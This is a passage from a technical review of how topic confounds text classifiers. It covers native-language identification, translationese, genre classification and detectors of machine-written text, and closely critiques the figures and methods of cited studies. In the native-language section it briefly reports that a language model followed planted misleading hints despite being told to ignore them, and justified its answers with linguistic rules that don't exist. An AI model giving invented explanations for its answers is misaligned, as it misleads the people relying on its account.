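Blanchard and colleagues' counts are enough to calculate a topic-only baseline for TOEFL11. A classifier that used only the prompt number and always picked the language with the most essays on that prompt would be right for 1,381 of the 12,100 essays, or 11.4%, compared with 9.1% for random guessing. The languages aren't perfectly balanced across prompts (prompt 6 has 12 essays by Italian speakers and 157 by Spanish speakers), but the prompt reveals very little about a writer's native language.

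The designers chose not to balance proficiency across languages. Gayed (2026) notes in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* that examiners rated 61.2% of the German speakers' essays high, but only 17.1% of the Japanese speakers'. The same calculation for the three score levels gives 14.0%, so an essay's score level is a better clue to the writer's language than its prompt is. Blanchard and colleagues argue that proficiency is a valid part of how each group writes. Their argument is reasonable for applicants who resemble those of 2006, but a classifier that has learned to associate fluent English with German speakers will make mistakes on fluent Japanese speakers.

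Tests with a held-out prompt suggest that the design worked for the assigned topic. The ordinary network of Kumar and colleagues lost 3.7 points on a new prompt, compared with 26.8 on new Reddit forums, though the forums differ in more than topic. Kulmizev and colleagues found that masking 100 prompt words lowered their classifiers' performance by about 2%. When they removed one prompt from both the training and the development data, the F1 score stayed at 84%, even though this removed 1,419 training essays.

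The most informative features in Kulmizev and colleagues' classifier were sequences of seven to nine characters from passages where writers discussed their own countries. A Japanese applicant can mention Japan in an essay about advertising and again in one about tourism, so the cue carries over to any new prompt. This shortcut therefore can't be exposed by holding out a prompt or removed by balancing the prompts.

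### Large language models and misleading hints

Large language models can now do this task without being trained for it. Zhang and Salle (2023) reported in *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 scored 91.7% on the TOEFL11 test essays. Ng and Markov (2024), in *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification*, listed earlier scores of 71.1% for a classifier that only counts words and 88.6% for the best classifier with hand-designed features. They also found that five smaller open models scored between 13.6% and 56.8% without training for the task. Because these scores were so far below GPT-4's, they suspected that GPT-4's training data had included the essays.

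Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, tested whether such models follow topical cues. They took essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers and ended each with a misleading hint, either a sign-off with a name and address from the wrong country or a stereotyped remark, such as one about drinking espresso at the bar. They instructed the model to ignore such hints. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had an average F1 score of 96.5% on the unaltered essays, 24.6% with a misleading sign-off and 31.0% with a misleading stereotype. Guessing would give about 25%. The models' explanations didn't mention the hints and sometimes cited linguistic rules that don't exist.

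Redacting names raised the score with misleading sign-offs to 95.6%. It did not help with the stereotypes, which contain few names, and the score on those was 28.3%. Uluslu and colleagues add that redaction can delete real evidence, such as a place name misspelled in a way that points to the writer's native language.

The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that high benchmark scores come from superficial clues. The model clearly follows a blatant hint that contradicts the grammar. But redacting names from the unaltered essays lowered its score only from 96.5% to 96.4%, so it didn't depend on the names there. It may have used cultural references, which redaction misses.

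Two other experiments separate wording from content more thoroughly. Uluslu and Schneider (2025), in *Investigating Linguistic Abilities of LLMs for Native Language Identification*, replaced the content words in essays from the same four groups with part-of-speech tags, so that "make products seem much better!" became "make N seem much J !". The accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 96.5% to 55.2%. The drop may reflect heavy dependence on content, but also how strange masked text is to a model that has never trained on it. A much smaller model trained on masked essays reached 89.2%, and 90.3% on essays from a different corpus. Function words, punctuation and word order evidently contain most of the evidence the task needs.

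The opposite manipulation keeps the content and changes the wording. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, did this with 450 learners' essays in nine groups, masking names and non-English words before GPT-4o classified them. GPT-4o scored 88.9% on the original essays, 85.1% after human experts had corrected the grammar with as few changes as possible, and 28.7% after another model had paraphrased the essays. The paraphrases largely preserved the meaning, so a model that relied mainly on topic should have done much better on them.

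The remaining 28.7% is well above the 11% expected from guessing among nine languages, and some of it may come from topic. Uluslu and colleagues suggest that anecdotes about a writer's culture survive both the masking and the paraphrase. Some first-language phrasing also survived, and GPT-4o often answered "Spanish" when unsure, which raised its score on the Spanish speakers' essays.

The highest scores so far come from comparing the probabilities a model assigns to an essay's words, without asking it to name the writer's first language. In *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) put a sentence before each essay saying that the writer's first language was, for example, Turkish. They added up the log-probabilities of the essay's words, repeated this for every candidate language, and chose the language with the highest total.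 With names masked, Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.0% on TOEFL essays by speakers of nine languages and 92.0% on a newer corpus that wasn't public when Meta released the model. Both grammar and topic can affect the total, since a missing article can raise it for Turkish and so can a description of a Turkish wedding. Uluslu and colleagues leave open which signals produce the scores.

Training on balanced topics also seems to help on Reddit, where the problem was severe in 2019. Nicholls and Alperin confirmed that topics there still differ by native language: German users often discussed refugees and political ideologies, and Turkish users often discussed Islam and history. They found no such division in TOEFL11. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the TOEFL11 essays and tested it on Reddit comments with the nouns masked. Training raised its accuracy over six groups from 46.3% to 78.7%. Each test text joined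 many comments by one author, about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes the task much easier than classifying single posts. The comments may also have been in Llama's original training data, but that alone wouldn't explain the 32-point gain, because the model had the same advantage before it was trained on the essays.

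## Translated text: measuring how much accuracy topic alone could explain

Like learners of English, translators leave traces of another language in what they write. They tend to follow the original's sentence structure, simplify the text, and spell out what was implicit. Linguists call these traces *translationese*, a term from 1986 that implies nothing about quality. Many are differences in frequency that few readers would notice. For example, frequent use of "auch" ("also") is one of the strongest signs that a German speech from the European Parliament was not translated, according to *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026). Detecting translationese is useful because translation software learns better from texts that people translated in the same direction as the software will.

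Originals and translations usually come from different people, who talk about different things. In the parliament's German records, most of the originals are speeches by German and Austrian members, while the translations from Spanish are of speeches by Spanish members, who have more reason to mention Bilbao. A place name can therefore indicate a translation more clearly than any grammatical pattern.

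In *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese*, Rabinovich and Wintner (2016) showed that other differences between texts can easily hide translationese. They mixed English originals with translations from French, half from the European Parliament and half from the Canadian one, and had an algorithm sort the texts into two clusters using only function words. The clusters matched the parliament for 93.7% of the texts and translation status for 50.3%, which is chance level. Even function words varied more with the parliament than with translation, though the two parliaments differ in more than topic.

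### From place names to a measurement

*Explaining Translationese* (Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2022) compared classifiers that distinguish original from translated text, using 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half originals and half translations from Spanish. A linear classifier with 108 hand-designed features reached 73.2% accuracy, and a multilingual version of BERT reached 92.2%. The linear classifier scored 92.0% when given the numbers that BERT computes from a paragraph, so BERT's advantage came from what it extracted from the text.

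To find out what that was, they used integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's prediction among the words of its input. "Nicaragua", "bilbao" and "colombia" were among the strongest signs of a translation, and "stuttgart" was among the strongest signs of an original. But they ranked words by average contribution, so a rare word can come near the top. The ranking also doesn't show how much of the 19-point gap comes from topic.

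Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) used the same paragraphs to try to measure how much accuracy topic alone could explain, in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*. They considered both the case where nobody knows which topics predict the label and the case where certain signals, such as place names, are already suspected.

### The topic floor

If nobody knows the confound, an algorithm can group the paragraphs by topic without seeing the labels. The question is then whether each group consists mainly of originals or mainly of translations. For topic k, with O(k) originals, T(k) translations and n(k) paragraphs in total, Borah and colleagues define the alignment as the share of the more common label:

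align(k) = max(O(k), T(k)) / n(k)

This is 0.5 for an even split and 1 if every paragraph has the same label. They then average over all topics, weighting each by its share of the N paragraphs:

Σ [n(k)/N] × [max(O(k), T(k)) / n(k)] = (1/N) × Σ max(O(k), T(k))

The n(k) cancels, which leaves a standard measure called *cluster purity*. Purity is the share of items labeled correctly when every cluster is given its majority label. The two calculations agree on an invented collection of 200 paragraphs.

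| Topic | Originals | Translations | Total | Alignment | Correct by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries | 15 | 45 | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Budget | 55 | 45 | 100 | 0.55 | 55 |
| Energy | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

The weighted average is 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.65, which equals the share of paragraphs for which the majority label is right (130 of 200). The measure is therefore a topic-only baseline that doesn't require labeling the topics by hand.

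Borah and colleagues grouped the real paragraphs with LDA, using eleven settings from 2 to 500 topics, and with BERTopic, which clusters embeddings and sets the number of topics automatically (207 here). Purity ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. LDA did best with 10, 20 and 30 topics, at 0.611 to 0.618, and BERTopic scored 0.62. They call this figure the *topic floor*, after the noise floor in electronics, the level of background noise below which an engineer can't detect a signal. They recommend that a classifier on this dataset should have to beat 0.62 instead of the usual 0.5. BERT and the hand-designed features both do so easily.

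### How far to trust the floor

Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, even when the clusters are meaningless. *TopicGPT* (2023), which introduces a method for finding topics with language models, notes that purity reaches 1 when every cluster contains a single item. Small random clusters also have uneven label splits by chance. If two labels are equally common and N paragraphs are divided randomly into K clusters of equal size, the expected purity is roughly 0.5 + 0.4 × √(K/N). For 42,000 paragraphs, that gives 0.506 with 10 clusters, 0.528 with 207 and 0.544 with 500.

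So chance could account for about 3 of the 12 points by which BERTopic exceeds 0.5, but less than 1 of the 11 points for LDA with 10 topics. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because paragraphs from the same speech share a label and often a topic. Borah and colleagues varied the number of topics but didn't report a chance level. *HuBERTopic* (2023), which applies topic models to recorded speech, reports one based on purity over 100 random assignments. Another way to correct for chance would be to learn each topic's majority label from half of the speeches and score it on the other half. Chance has little effect here, though, because it would raise purity as the number of topics grew, whereas LDA's purity peaked at 10 to 30 topics and was lower at 500.

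Like any topic-only baseline, the floor shows only that BERT could use topic, not that it does, as Borah and colleagues acknowledge. As a check, they trained BERT to predict each paragraph's topic. It was right for 83% of paragraphs with two LDA topics, 64% with ten, and 57% with BERTopic's 207. BERT can evidently recognise these topics when trained to, so it plausibly also uses them to spot translations.

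They also concede that some of the clusters may reflect translationese, and results from Rabinovich and Wintner support this concern. When Rabinovich and Wintner clustered texts from the European Parliament alone, again by function words, the two clusters matched translation status for 88.6% of the texts. They scored the clusters by majority label, which is equivalent to measuring purity. Anyone who took those clusters for topics would therefore report a floor of 0.886, even though the clustering used almost no topical words. LDA and BERTopic respond much more to content, but the calculation still can't distinguish topic from translationese.

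The floor can also be too low. Borah and colleagues call 0.62 an upper bound on how well topic predicts the label, but that holds only if each paragraph has one topic and these algorithms found the right topics. A paragraph about the budget that mentions Bilbao goes into the budget cluster, so the clue in the place name is lost. Borah and colleagues found little sign of geographical topics in LDA's output, even though place names had raised the suspicion in the first place.

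Scoring above the floor doesn't prove that a model has learned the intended signal. BERT's accuracy is 30 points above it, but those points could come from punctuation, the habits of individual speakers, or names that the clusters missed. A score below the floor can still be meaningful if the classifier is given only grammatical categories, because it then can't use topical words. The floor is most useful as a warning that weak results from models given the whole text may reflect topic alone.

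### Masking the names

To test the topic cues they already suspected, Borah and colleagues masked names of places, people and organisations with the tags [LOC], [PER] and [ORG]. They then trained and tested BERT on every combination of masked and unmasked text.

| | Tested on unmasked text | Tested on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unmasked text | 92% | 90% |
| Trained on masked text | 89% | 89% |

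Masking the names that the software caught lowered BERT's accuracy by two or three points. The Reddit classifier of Kumar and colleagues lost about 20 points when they masked just 20 words in its test posts, so BERT depended far less on those names than the Reddit classifier did on those words.

But the software missed many of the names. Borah and colleagues compared seven name taggers on 800 hand-annotated sentences from the parliament, and the one they chose found only 42% of the names. About a third of what it marked was wrong. They report 202,036 entities in 29,580 training paragraphs, or nearly seven per paragraph of about 80 tokens, whereas the hand-annotated sample has about one name for every two sentences. Unless they counted word fragments, the masking also removed many ordinary words. The small drop is only a rough guide to how much the names matter.

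After masking, simple past forms such as "besuchte" ("visited") replaced Spanish place names among the top 20 signs of a translation. Borah and colleagues conclude from this that BERT had moved closer to real translationese. That is plausible, because spoken German often uses a different past tense and translators may have written the speeches up in a more formal style. But the same list includes "planeten" and "priester", which look like topic words. The top two signs of an original were a bullet point and "alpen". The bullet point is probably an accident of how the records were formatted, and neither masking names nor measuring a topic floor would address that problem.

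In a more drastic test, they replaced every word with its part of speech and trained a smaller BERT on the result. It scored 78%, so grammar alone accounts for most of the 92% accuracy. The remaining 14 points depend on the words themselves, which reflect both the topic and the translator's preferences, and this experiment can't show how much each contributes.

The 78% may also help explain why masking lowered accuracy so little. In log-odds, a grammar cue that is right 78% of the time adds ln(0.78/0.22) ≈ 1.27, and a topic cue that is right 62% of the time adds ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49. If each cue's strength were constant across paragraphs, and the two were independent given the label, topic would never outweigh grammar. But their strength varies, so topic can still determine the prediction when a paragraph's grammar is ambiguous.

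### Newer models and matched content

Later researchers have mostly responded by keeping topical words away from the classifier. Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, used English and German speeches from the European Parliament, half of them originals and half translations. The newer pretrained models DeBERTa and DistilBERT classified more than 96% of whole documents correctly, while a classifier limited to structural features had F1 scores between 74% and 84%. Kunilovskaya preferred the structural classifier, partly because of the findings of Borah and colleagues, but did not compute a topic floor for the corpus, so it is unknown how much of the pretrained models' accuracy comes from topic.

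Part-of-speech tags can also help identify translated fiction. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) compared paragraphs from 115 English novels with paragraphs from translations of 106 foreign ones. Their classifier was 76.0% accurate on books it hadn't trained on, close to the 78% for parliamentary speeches. Some of that accuracy could come from differences in period, since the English novels date from 1800 to 1930, while the translations include recent output from Google Translate and another machine translation system.

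A classifier that avoids topical features can still rely on other quirks of a corpus. Valentini and colleagues also avoided topical features, and their classifier scored 99.8% on both German and Spanish texts of about 2,000 tokens. On a version of the corpus that keeps only speeches by confirmed native speakers, it scored 96.7% for German and 88.5% for Spanish. Having less than half as much training data may explain some of the drop, but part of the near-perfect score probably came from how the larger corpus was put together.

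A more thorough solution is to compare translations of the same text, so that content can't reveal the label. In *Translationese-index*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models translate English passages into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically. This changes the target signal from whether a text is a translation to how strongly it reads like one. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on matched pairs from *Oliver Twist*. It scored 95.0% on new passages from the novel, 83.6% on other Dickens novels and 82.1% on modern American texts. Since topic was independent of the label in training, a topical shortcut can't explain the lower scores on other texts. They probably reflect poor coverage, because the model was trained on only one novel.

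Their own measure held up better, with 95.8%, 92.7% and 95.2% on the same three tests. It uses two small language models, one trained further on the literal translations and the other on the idiomatic ones. A text's score is its log-probability under the literal model minus its log-probability under the idiomatic model. An unfamiliar topic should lower both by a similar amount, so its effect largely cancels out. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because Liu and colleagues chose its cut-off separately on each test set to maximise accuracy, which they couldn't do for XLM-RoBERTa.

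In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) found a similar limit in a related task, distinguishing human and machine translations of the same source sentences. Their classifiers did well on European Union legislation but caught far fewer machine translations in medical and conversational texts, or when the translations came from an unfamiliar system. The classifiers did substantially better on new material when given passages of up to 300 tokens instead of single sentences.

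## Genre classification: missing topics and synthetic texts to fill them

Poor coverage probably caused the lower scores outside *Oliver Twist*. Researchers have measured this effect on a larger scale in genre classification. Search engines can use genre to separate reviews from news reports, and builders of language models can use it to check what kinds of writing they train on. People easily recognise a genre across topics, so someone who can recognise a review of a kettle can also recognise a review of an opera.

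*BERT Goes Off-Topic* (Roussinov and Sharoff, 2023) tested whether pretrained language models can do the same. It was the first large measurement for models such as BERT. Petrenz and Webber had studied the question in 2010, but with older classifiers and articles from one newspaper.

### Removing one topic at a time

Roussinov and Sharoff assembled about 1.7 million English texts in six genres, taking each genre from a single source.

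| Genre | Source | Texts | Topics the source favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Partisan news articles | 126,755 | Politics, daily life |
| Instruction | Stack Exchange | 127,472 | Nature, engineering |
| News | Newswire reports | 16,389 | Markets, politics |
| Personal | Blogs | 16,432 | Daily life |
| Information | Wikipedia | 97,575 | Entertainment, sport, history |
| Review | Amazon | 1,302,495 | Entertainment, religion, arts |

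To find the topics, they trained a neural topic model related to LDA on ukWac, a collection of about two billion words from British web pages. They settled on 25 topics and named each one from its keywords, such as "game", "club" and "team" for sport. One of the 25 is really a group of short pages with little left on them except dates. The model scores every text on each topic.

For each topic, such as sport, they then ranked the texts of every genre by their score for that topic. From the top of each ranking they drew 300 test texts and an *on-topic* training set, and from the bottom an *off-topic* training set of the same size. Both training sets had equal numbers of texts from every genre, so any difference in the results came from which texts they contained. Each text was a 1,000-character passage from a random position, without digits or punctuation, which made it harder to recognise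 a source by its layout.

With 1,000 training texts per genre, RoBERTa-large reached an average F1 score of 94.9 out of 100 after on-topic training and 78.8 after off-topic training. With 30 texts per genre, it scored 77.0 and 52.1. (The paper's discussion gives averages of 86.4 and 66.8 for 1,000 texts, but its topic-by-topic scores for RoBERTa support the higher figures.)

Training on 180 on-topic texts, 30 for each genre, worked almost as well for RoBERTa as training on 6,000 off-topic ones. For BERT-large it worked considerably better, with a score of 79.5 against 68.8. A developer who can label even a few texts on the topic of interest should probably do that before collecting thousands on other topics. These results may somewhat exaggerate the advantage of on-topic texts, because the on-topic training texts come from the same end of the ranking as the test texts and may resemble them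 in more than subject, as two Wikipedia articles about footballers do.

The drop in score also depended on which topic was left out. With 1,000 texts per genre, RoBERTa's score fell by 2 points without geography and by 34 without software. Scores for single topics are noisy, though. On travel, the off-topic model did slightly worse with 100 texts per genre than with 30.

### What the gap measures

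The experiment removes sport from the training data for all six genres, so the classifier can't learn to associate sport with one of them, such as Wikipedia articles. Every test text is about sport, so the topic can't help the classifier tell genres apart at test time either. The experiment therefore mainly tests coverage, and it creates what Ye and colleagues call diversity shift.

It doesn't exclude shortcuts entirely, because the remaining topics are still unevenly spread across the genres. The newswire reports are disproportionately about markets, and the Amazon reviews about the arts. A classifier can learn that words about money indicate news, and then label a review of a football game as news because it complains about the price. On-topic training removes both this problem and the lack of coverage, since its texts all share one topic. A third training set, without sport but with the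 other topics spread evenly across the genres, would show how much of the gap each problem causes.

Drawing each genre from a single source is a more serious weakness. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, found that ukWac contains more about education and public services than Wikipedia does, and Wikipedia has more about species, villages and films. Each genre will therefore come with its own mix of topics, as well as its own house style, period and community of writers. A classifier could learn any of these instead of genre.

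Human raters identified the genre of 93% of a sample of the texts, slightly below RoBERTa's on-topic score of 94.9, which hints that RoBERTa used such cues. However, the two figures aren't strictly comparable, and a model might be better at the task than people are. Since the training and test texts came from the same six sources, cues to the source would raise both the on-topic and the off-topic scores. They don't explain the gap between the two, but the off-topic score of 78.8 is probably too optimistic for a classifier that has to recognise reviews from a newspaper instead of from Amazon.

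### Writing the missing texts

If labelled texts on a topic don't exist, a language model can generate some. Roussinov and Sharoff needed texts on the missing topic in the right genre, so they used keywords to control the topic and a different generator for each genre.

The keywords come from a score for every word *w* in a document *D*:

score(w, D) = n × Σ L(D, t) × L(w, t)

Here n is how often the word occurs in the document, L(D, t) is the document's score for topic t, L(w, t) is the word's score for that topic, and the sum runs over all 25 topics. In an invented example, a text is 80% about entertainment and 20% about sport. If "album" occurs three times and scores 0.05 for entertainment and 0 for sport, its total is 3 × (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12. If "time" also occurs three times and scores 0.01 for both topics, its total is 0.03. The ten highest-scoring words become the keywords, in the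 order they appear in the text.

Roussinov and Sharoff then trained six copies of T5, a small pretrained model that turns one text into another. Each copy learned to reconstruct the off-topic training texts of one genre from their keywords. They then gave the copies keywords from the on-topic test texts, without the genre labels. The keywords from a review of a Bob Marley album, for instance, produced a new review, an encyclopedia entry, a forum question and an opinion piece. The method therefore needs texts on the new topic, but they don't have to be labelled.

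The synthetic texts were poor. The encyclopedia entry described a musician called Eve who "opened fire to wits", and in the opinion piece the keyword "fire" became "Fire-fox". Still, adding one such text for every real one improved the classifiers. For comparison, the table includes synthetic texts from generators without topic control.

| Model and texts per genre | On-topic | Off-topic | Off-topic plus uncontrolled synthetic texts | Off-topic plus on-topic synthetic texts |
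|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa, 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 65.1 |
| RoBERTa, 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| BERT, 30 | 79.5 | 49.9 | 51.1 | 55.2 |
| BERT, 100 | 84.9 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 58.8 |
| BERT, 1,000 | 85.1 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 71.9 |

The topic-controlled texts closed between a tenth and a quarter of the gap. The uncontrolled ones made no significant difference, so extra text alone doesn't help.

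Further tests with parts of the method removed or changed support the same reading:

- When the researchers took the keywords from random off-topic texts, RoBERTa's score with 1,000 texts per genre fell back to 78.6.
- When they shuffled the genre labels of the synthetic texts, the benefit disappeared.
- Ten to twenty keywords worked best. With very few, the generator has no topic to follow, and with more than 100, it only learns to put back the small words between them.
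- Adding 100 synthetic texts to 1,000 real ones raised the score to 80.1, and adding 1,000 raised it to 81.7. Adding 3,000 or 5,000 brought no significant further gain.
- Training on 1,000 synthetic texts per genre and no real ones gave 78.6, about the same as training on the real off-topic texts.

These tests don't show why the on-topic texts help. One possible reason is coverage, because the texts supply the missing vocabulary. Another is decorrelation, because each set of keywords is used to generate a text in every genre, so topic can't predict the label in the synthetic half of the data.

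The effect also varied by topic, which the averages don't show. Adding 1,000 synthetic texts per genre raised RoBERTa's score on 17 topics and lowered it on 8. Software rose from 62.3 to 79.1 and sport from 65.9 to 79.3, but business fell from 93.8 to 88.5. The initial gap averaged about 9 points for the eight topics that got worse and about 21 for the others. Low-quality texts may do more harm than good on topics the classifier already handles. Chance would also produce some of this pattern, because an off-topic score that is high by chance makes the gap look small and leaves less room to improve.

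Roussinov and Sharoff report that little recovery is possible when a topic occurs almost entirely in one genre. Their example is law, which appears mostly in news in their corpus, and they say that the generators write poor legal texts in other genres. (Their other example is science in "academic texts", which is not one of the six genres.) The scores for law fit this explanation only at the smallest training size, where the synthetic texts lowered RoBERTa's score by 4 points. They raised it by 5 points with 100 texts per genre and by 8 with 1,000. The explanation is also incomplete, since the generators train on the texts least about law, which include little legal writing in any genre. A strong link between topic and genre might instead cause problems in the test set, if even the most "legal" blog posts are barely about law.

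### Telling a model to ignore topic

A chatbot can classify texts without any training if the prompt contains a few labelled examples. Roussinov and Sharoff tried this with ChatGPT in early 2023, asking it to choose between two genres after seeing five examples of each. It was right 83% of the time with on-topic examples and 42% with off-topic ones. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 72 tests, the lower figure is consistent with guessing. ChatGPT had to write down its criteria first, and some were plainly topical, such as that the texts of one class were about musicians and their careers.

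Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, repeated the test with six models and added a second task, distinguishing human from machine-written text. For this they had Claude 3 Sonnet imitate human arguments, news reports and reviews "on the same topic and in the same style". They compared three prompts:

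- The basic prompt left the model to work out the difference between the classes from the examples.
- The brief instruction told it not to use topic as a criterion.
- The detailed instruction also named subjects to disregard, such as business and sport, and ruled out text length. For genre, it added a list of things to look at, including formality, sentence structure and the use of "I" or "you".

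The figures are accuracies in per cent, and guessing would give 50%.

| Task and model | On-topic examples, basic prompt | Off-topic, basic prompt | Off-topic, brief instruction | Off-topic, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre: GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Genre: Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| Genre: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Genre: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
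| Genre: Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Genre: GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Detection: GPT-4o | 82.8 | 65.2 | 68.4 | 85.2 |
| Detection: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.6 | 73.2 | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| Detection: Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 76.4 |
| Detection: GPT-3.5 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 67.2 | 66.0 |

Off-topic examples made every model worse at classifying genre. GPT-4o scored highest with on-topic examples, but with off-topic ones it did only a little better than the 64.4% scored by a BERT model trained on the same handful of texts.

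Each figure is based on 250 test texts, ten for each of the 25 topics, so one text changes a score by 0.4 points. GPT-4o's gap on genre equals 54 texts, and its gain from the detailed instruction equals 18. The ten texts on a topic also share one pair of genres and one set of examples, so an unlucky choice of examples affects all ten. The gap is large and consistent enough to be credible despite these limitations, but differences of two or three points between prompts are too small to interpret.

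For genre, the detailed instruction tells the model to ignore topic and explains what genre consists of. Roussinov and colleagues removed parts of it to see which mattered. GPT-4o's score fell from 76.0% to 72.8% without the list of genre features, and to 74.4% without the explanation of what counts as topical. These drops amount to eight and four texts, so they suggest only weakly that the list helped more than the explanation.

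The detection result is better evidence that the prohibition itself can work, because that prompt contained no list of stylistic features. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 20 points and brought both GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet to about the level they had reached with on-topic examples. This doesn't prove that the gap closed, because the researchers tried the detailed instruction only with off-topic examples, and it might have raised the on-topic scores too. Some of the gain could also come from the ban on using length.

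Instructing a model to ignore topic doesn't always work. Llama-3.3-70B had such an instruction in the native-language experiments of Uluslu and colleagues and still followed the misleading sign-offs. But a sign-off with a foreign address is a much more obvious cue than a difference in subject between a few examples, and a warning may not be enough to counter it.

Leaving out the examples avoids the problem, since the model then has no sample topics to learn from. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) gave models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025), only a description of eight genres. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the best average ranks across all the study's tasks, though GPT-5 did not beat GPT-4o on every test. On genre, a small classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa and trained on labelled English and Slovenian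 web texts outperformed most of the large models. The genre tests were small, with 272 English texts and 80 in each of three other languages, and the researchers had removed difficult texts from the non-English sets. They did not vary the topics, so the results show how well GPT-5 recognises genre from a description, but not whether off-topic examples would still mislead it.

### Detectors of machine-written text

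People use detectors of machine-written text on essays, peer reviews and news, so no training set can cover every subject that comes up. Like the genre classifiers, most detectors are small models trained on labelled examples, and topic affects them in a similar way.

Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, looked for this effect inside a BERT detector. They trained it on student essays about two subjects, car-free cities and distance learning, and searched its 36,864 intermediate neurons for those that responded most strongly to topical keywords. They kept only neurons that did so in both human and machine-written essays, because these should carry information about topic but little about the label. Switching off 20 of them raised accuracy by up to 7 points on essays about other subjects and on four other datasets, while switching off random neurons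 had almost no effect. This is better evidence that a detector relies on topic than a low score on new topics, because the test texts stayed the same and only the topical neurons changed.

The method depends on finding words that are purely topical. When Borile and Abrate used LDA to find them, some of the "topics" separated human from machine-written essays perfectly, even though all the essays were on one subject. Removing neurons tied to those topics lowered accuracy by up to 5 points. The topic floor for translated text has the same weakness.

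Other experiments change the genre and source of the texts as well as their topic. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa-large to detect machine-written text on nine of the ten collections in the MAGE benchmark, which include Yelp reviews, news stories and Reddit debates, and tested it on the tenth. The same 27 language models produced the machine-written texts throughout. When it wrongly flagged only 1% of human texts, the detector caught 80.1% of machine-written texts in the ordinary test and an average of 58.8% in the unfamiliar collections, ranging from 86.6% on one set of Reddit debates to 27.4% on one set of news stories.

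Even these figures overstate the detector's performance, because they assume that someone resets its threshold for each new collection. Without that adjustment, it classified 60.4% of the human texts as machine-written with at least 95% certainty. Nearly all of its confident mistakes were of this kind, and it rarely mistook machine-written text for human writing. It may have learned what human writing looks like in nine collections and treated everything else as machine-written. If so, the problem is specifically that its training data covered too narrow a range of human writing.

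More varied training data should then reduce false alarms, and one recent experiment seems to confirm this. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (Morloher, Reschke and Mady, 2026) tested detectors on 1,199 human news articles and 3,597 machine-written ones based on the same headlines. A RoBERTa detector trained on questions and answers caught nearly all the machine-written articles but also flagged 43.37% of the human ones. After training on a broader mix of web texts, it flagged only one human article (0.08%) but caught just 48% of the machine-written ones. The first detector would still have higher overall accuracy, about 89% compared with 61%, because three quarters of the test articles were machine-written.

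But the variety of the training data may not explain this result. DistilBERT, trained on the same questions and answers as the first detector, also flagged only one human article and caught 46% of the machine-written ones, so changing the model had almost the same effect as changing the data. Both changes may mostly have shifted the threshold for flagging a text. The test articles also came from different language models than the training texts, and *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) reports that accurate detectors often perform poorly when the conditions of generation change.

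Shen and colleagues found that pooling several benchmarks helped, but detectors still scored far lower than on familiar data. Labelled texts from the new setting helped much more in one comparison. On a benchmark of human, machine-written and mixed academic texts, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 72.7% on an unfamiliar kind of text. Further training on a small set of that kind raised it to 91.5%, much as a few on-topic texts helped genre classifiers.

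On MAGE, they tried using only ten labelled examples per class. They first trained a detector to adapt quickly by training it on one familiar collection after another, then combined its predictions with those of the ordinary detector. This raised the share of machine-written texts caught from 58.8% to 69.0%. In a related test on a different benchmark, giving the detector 50 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, so most of the benefit probably came from the initial training.

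A detector can also avoid vocabulary altogether. The one in *WaveDetect* (2026) analyses how the probabilities a language model assigns to a text rise and fall from word to word. On unfamiliar topics, its average score was 0.956, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two detectors trained on the texts themselves, including RoBERTa, averaged about 0.42, so they ranked human texts as more machine-like than machine texts slightly more often than not. Probabilities can still depend on topic, however. Three other methods that need no labelled training texts did fairly well on average but much worse on legal texts.

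## Authorship: choosing comparison texts so that topic cannot give the answer

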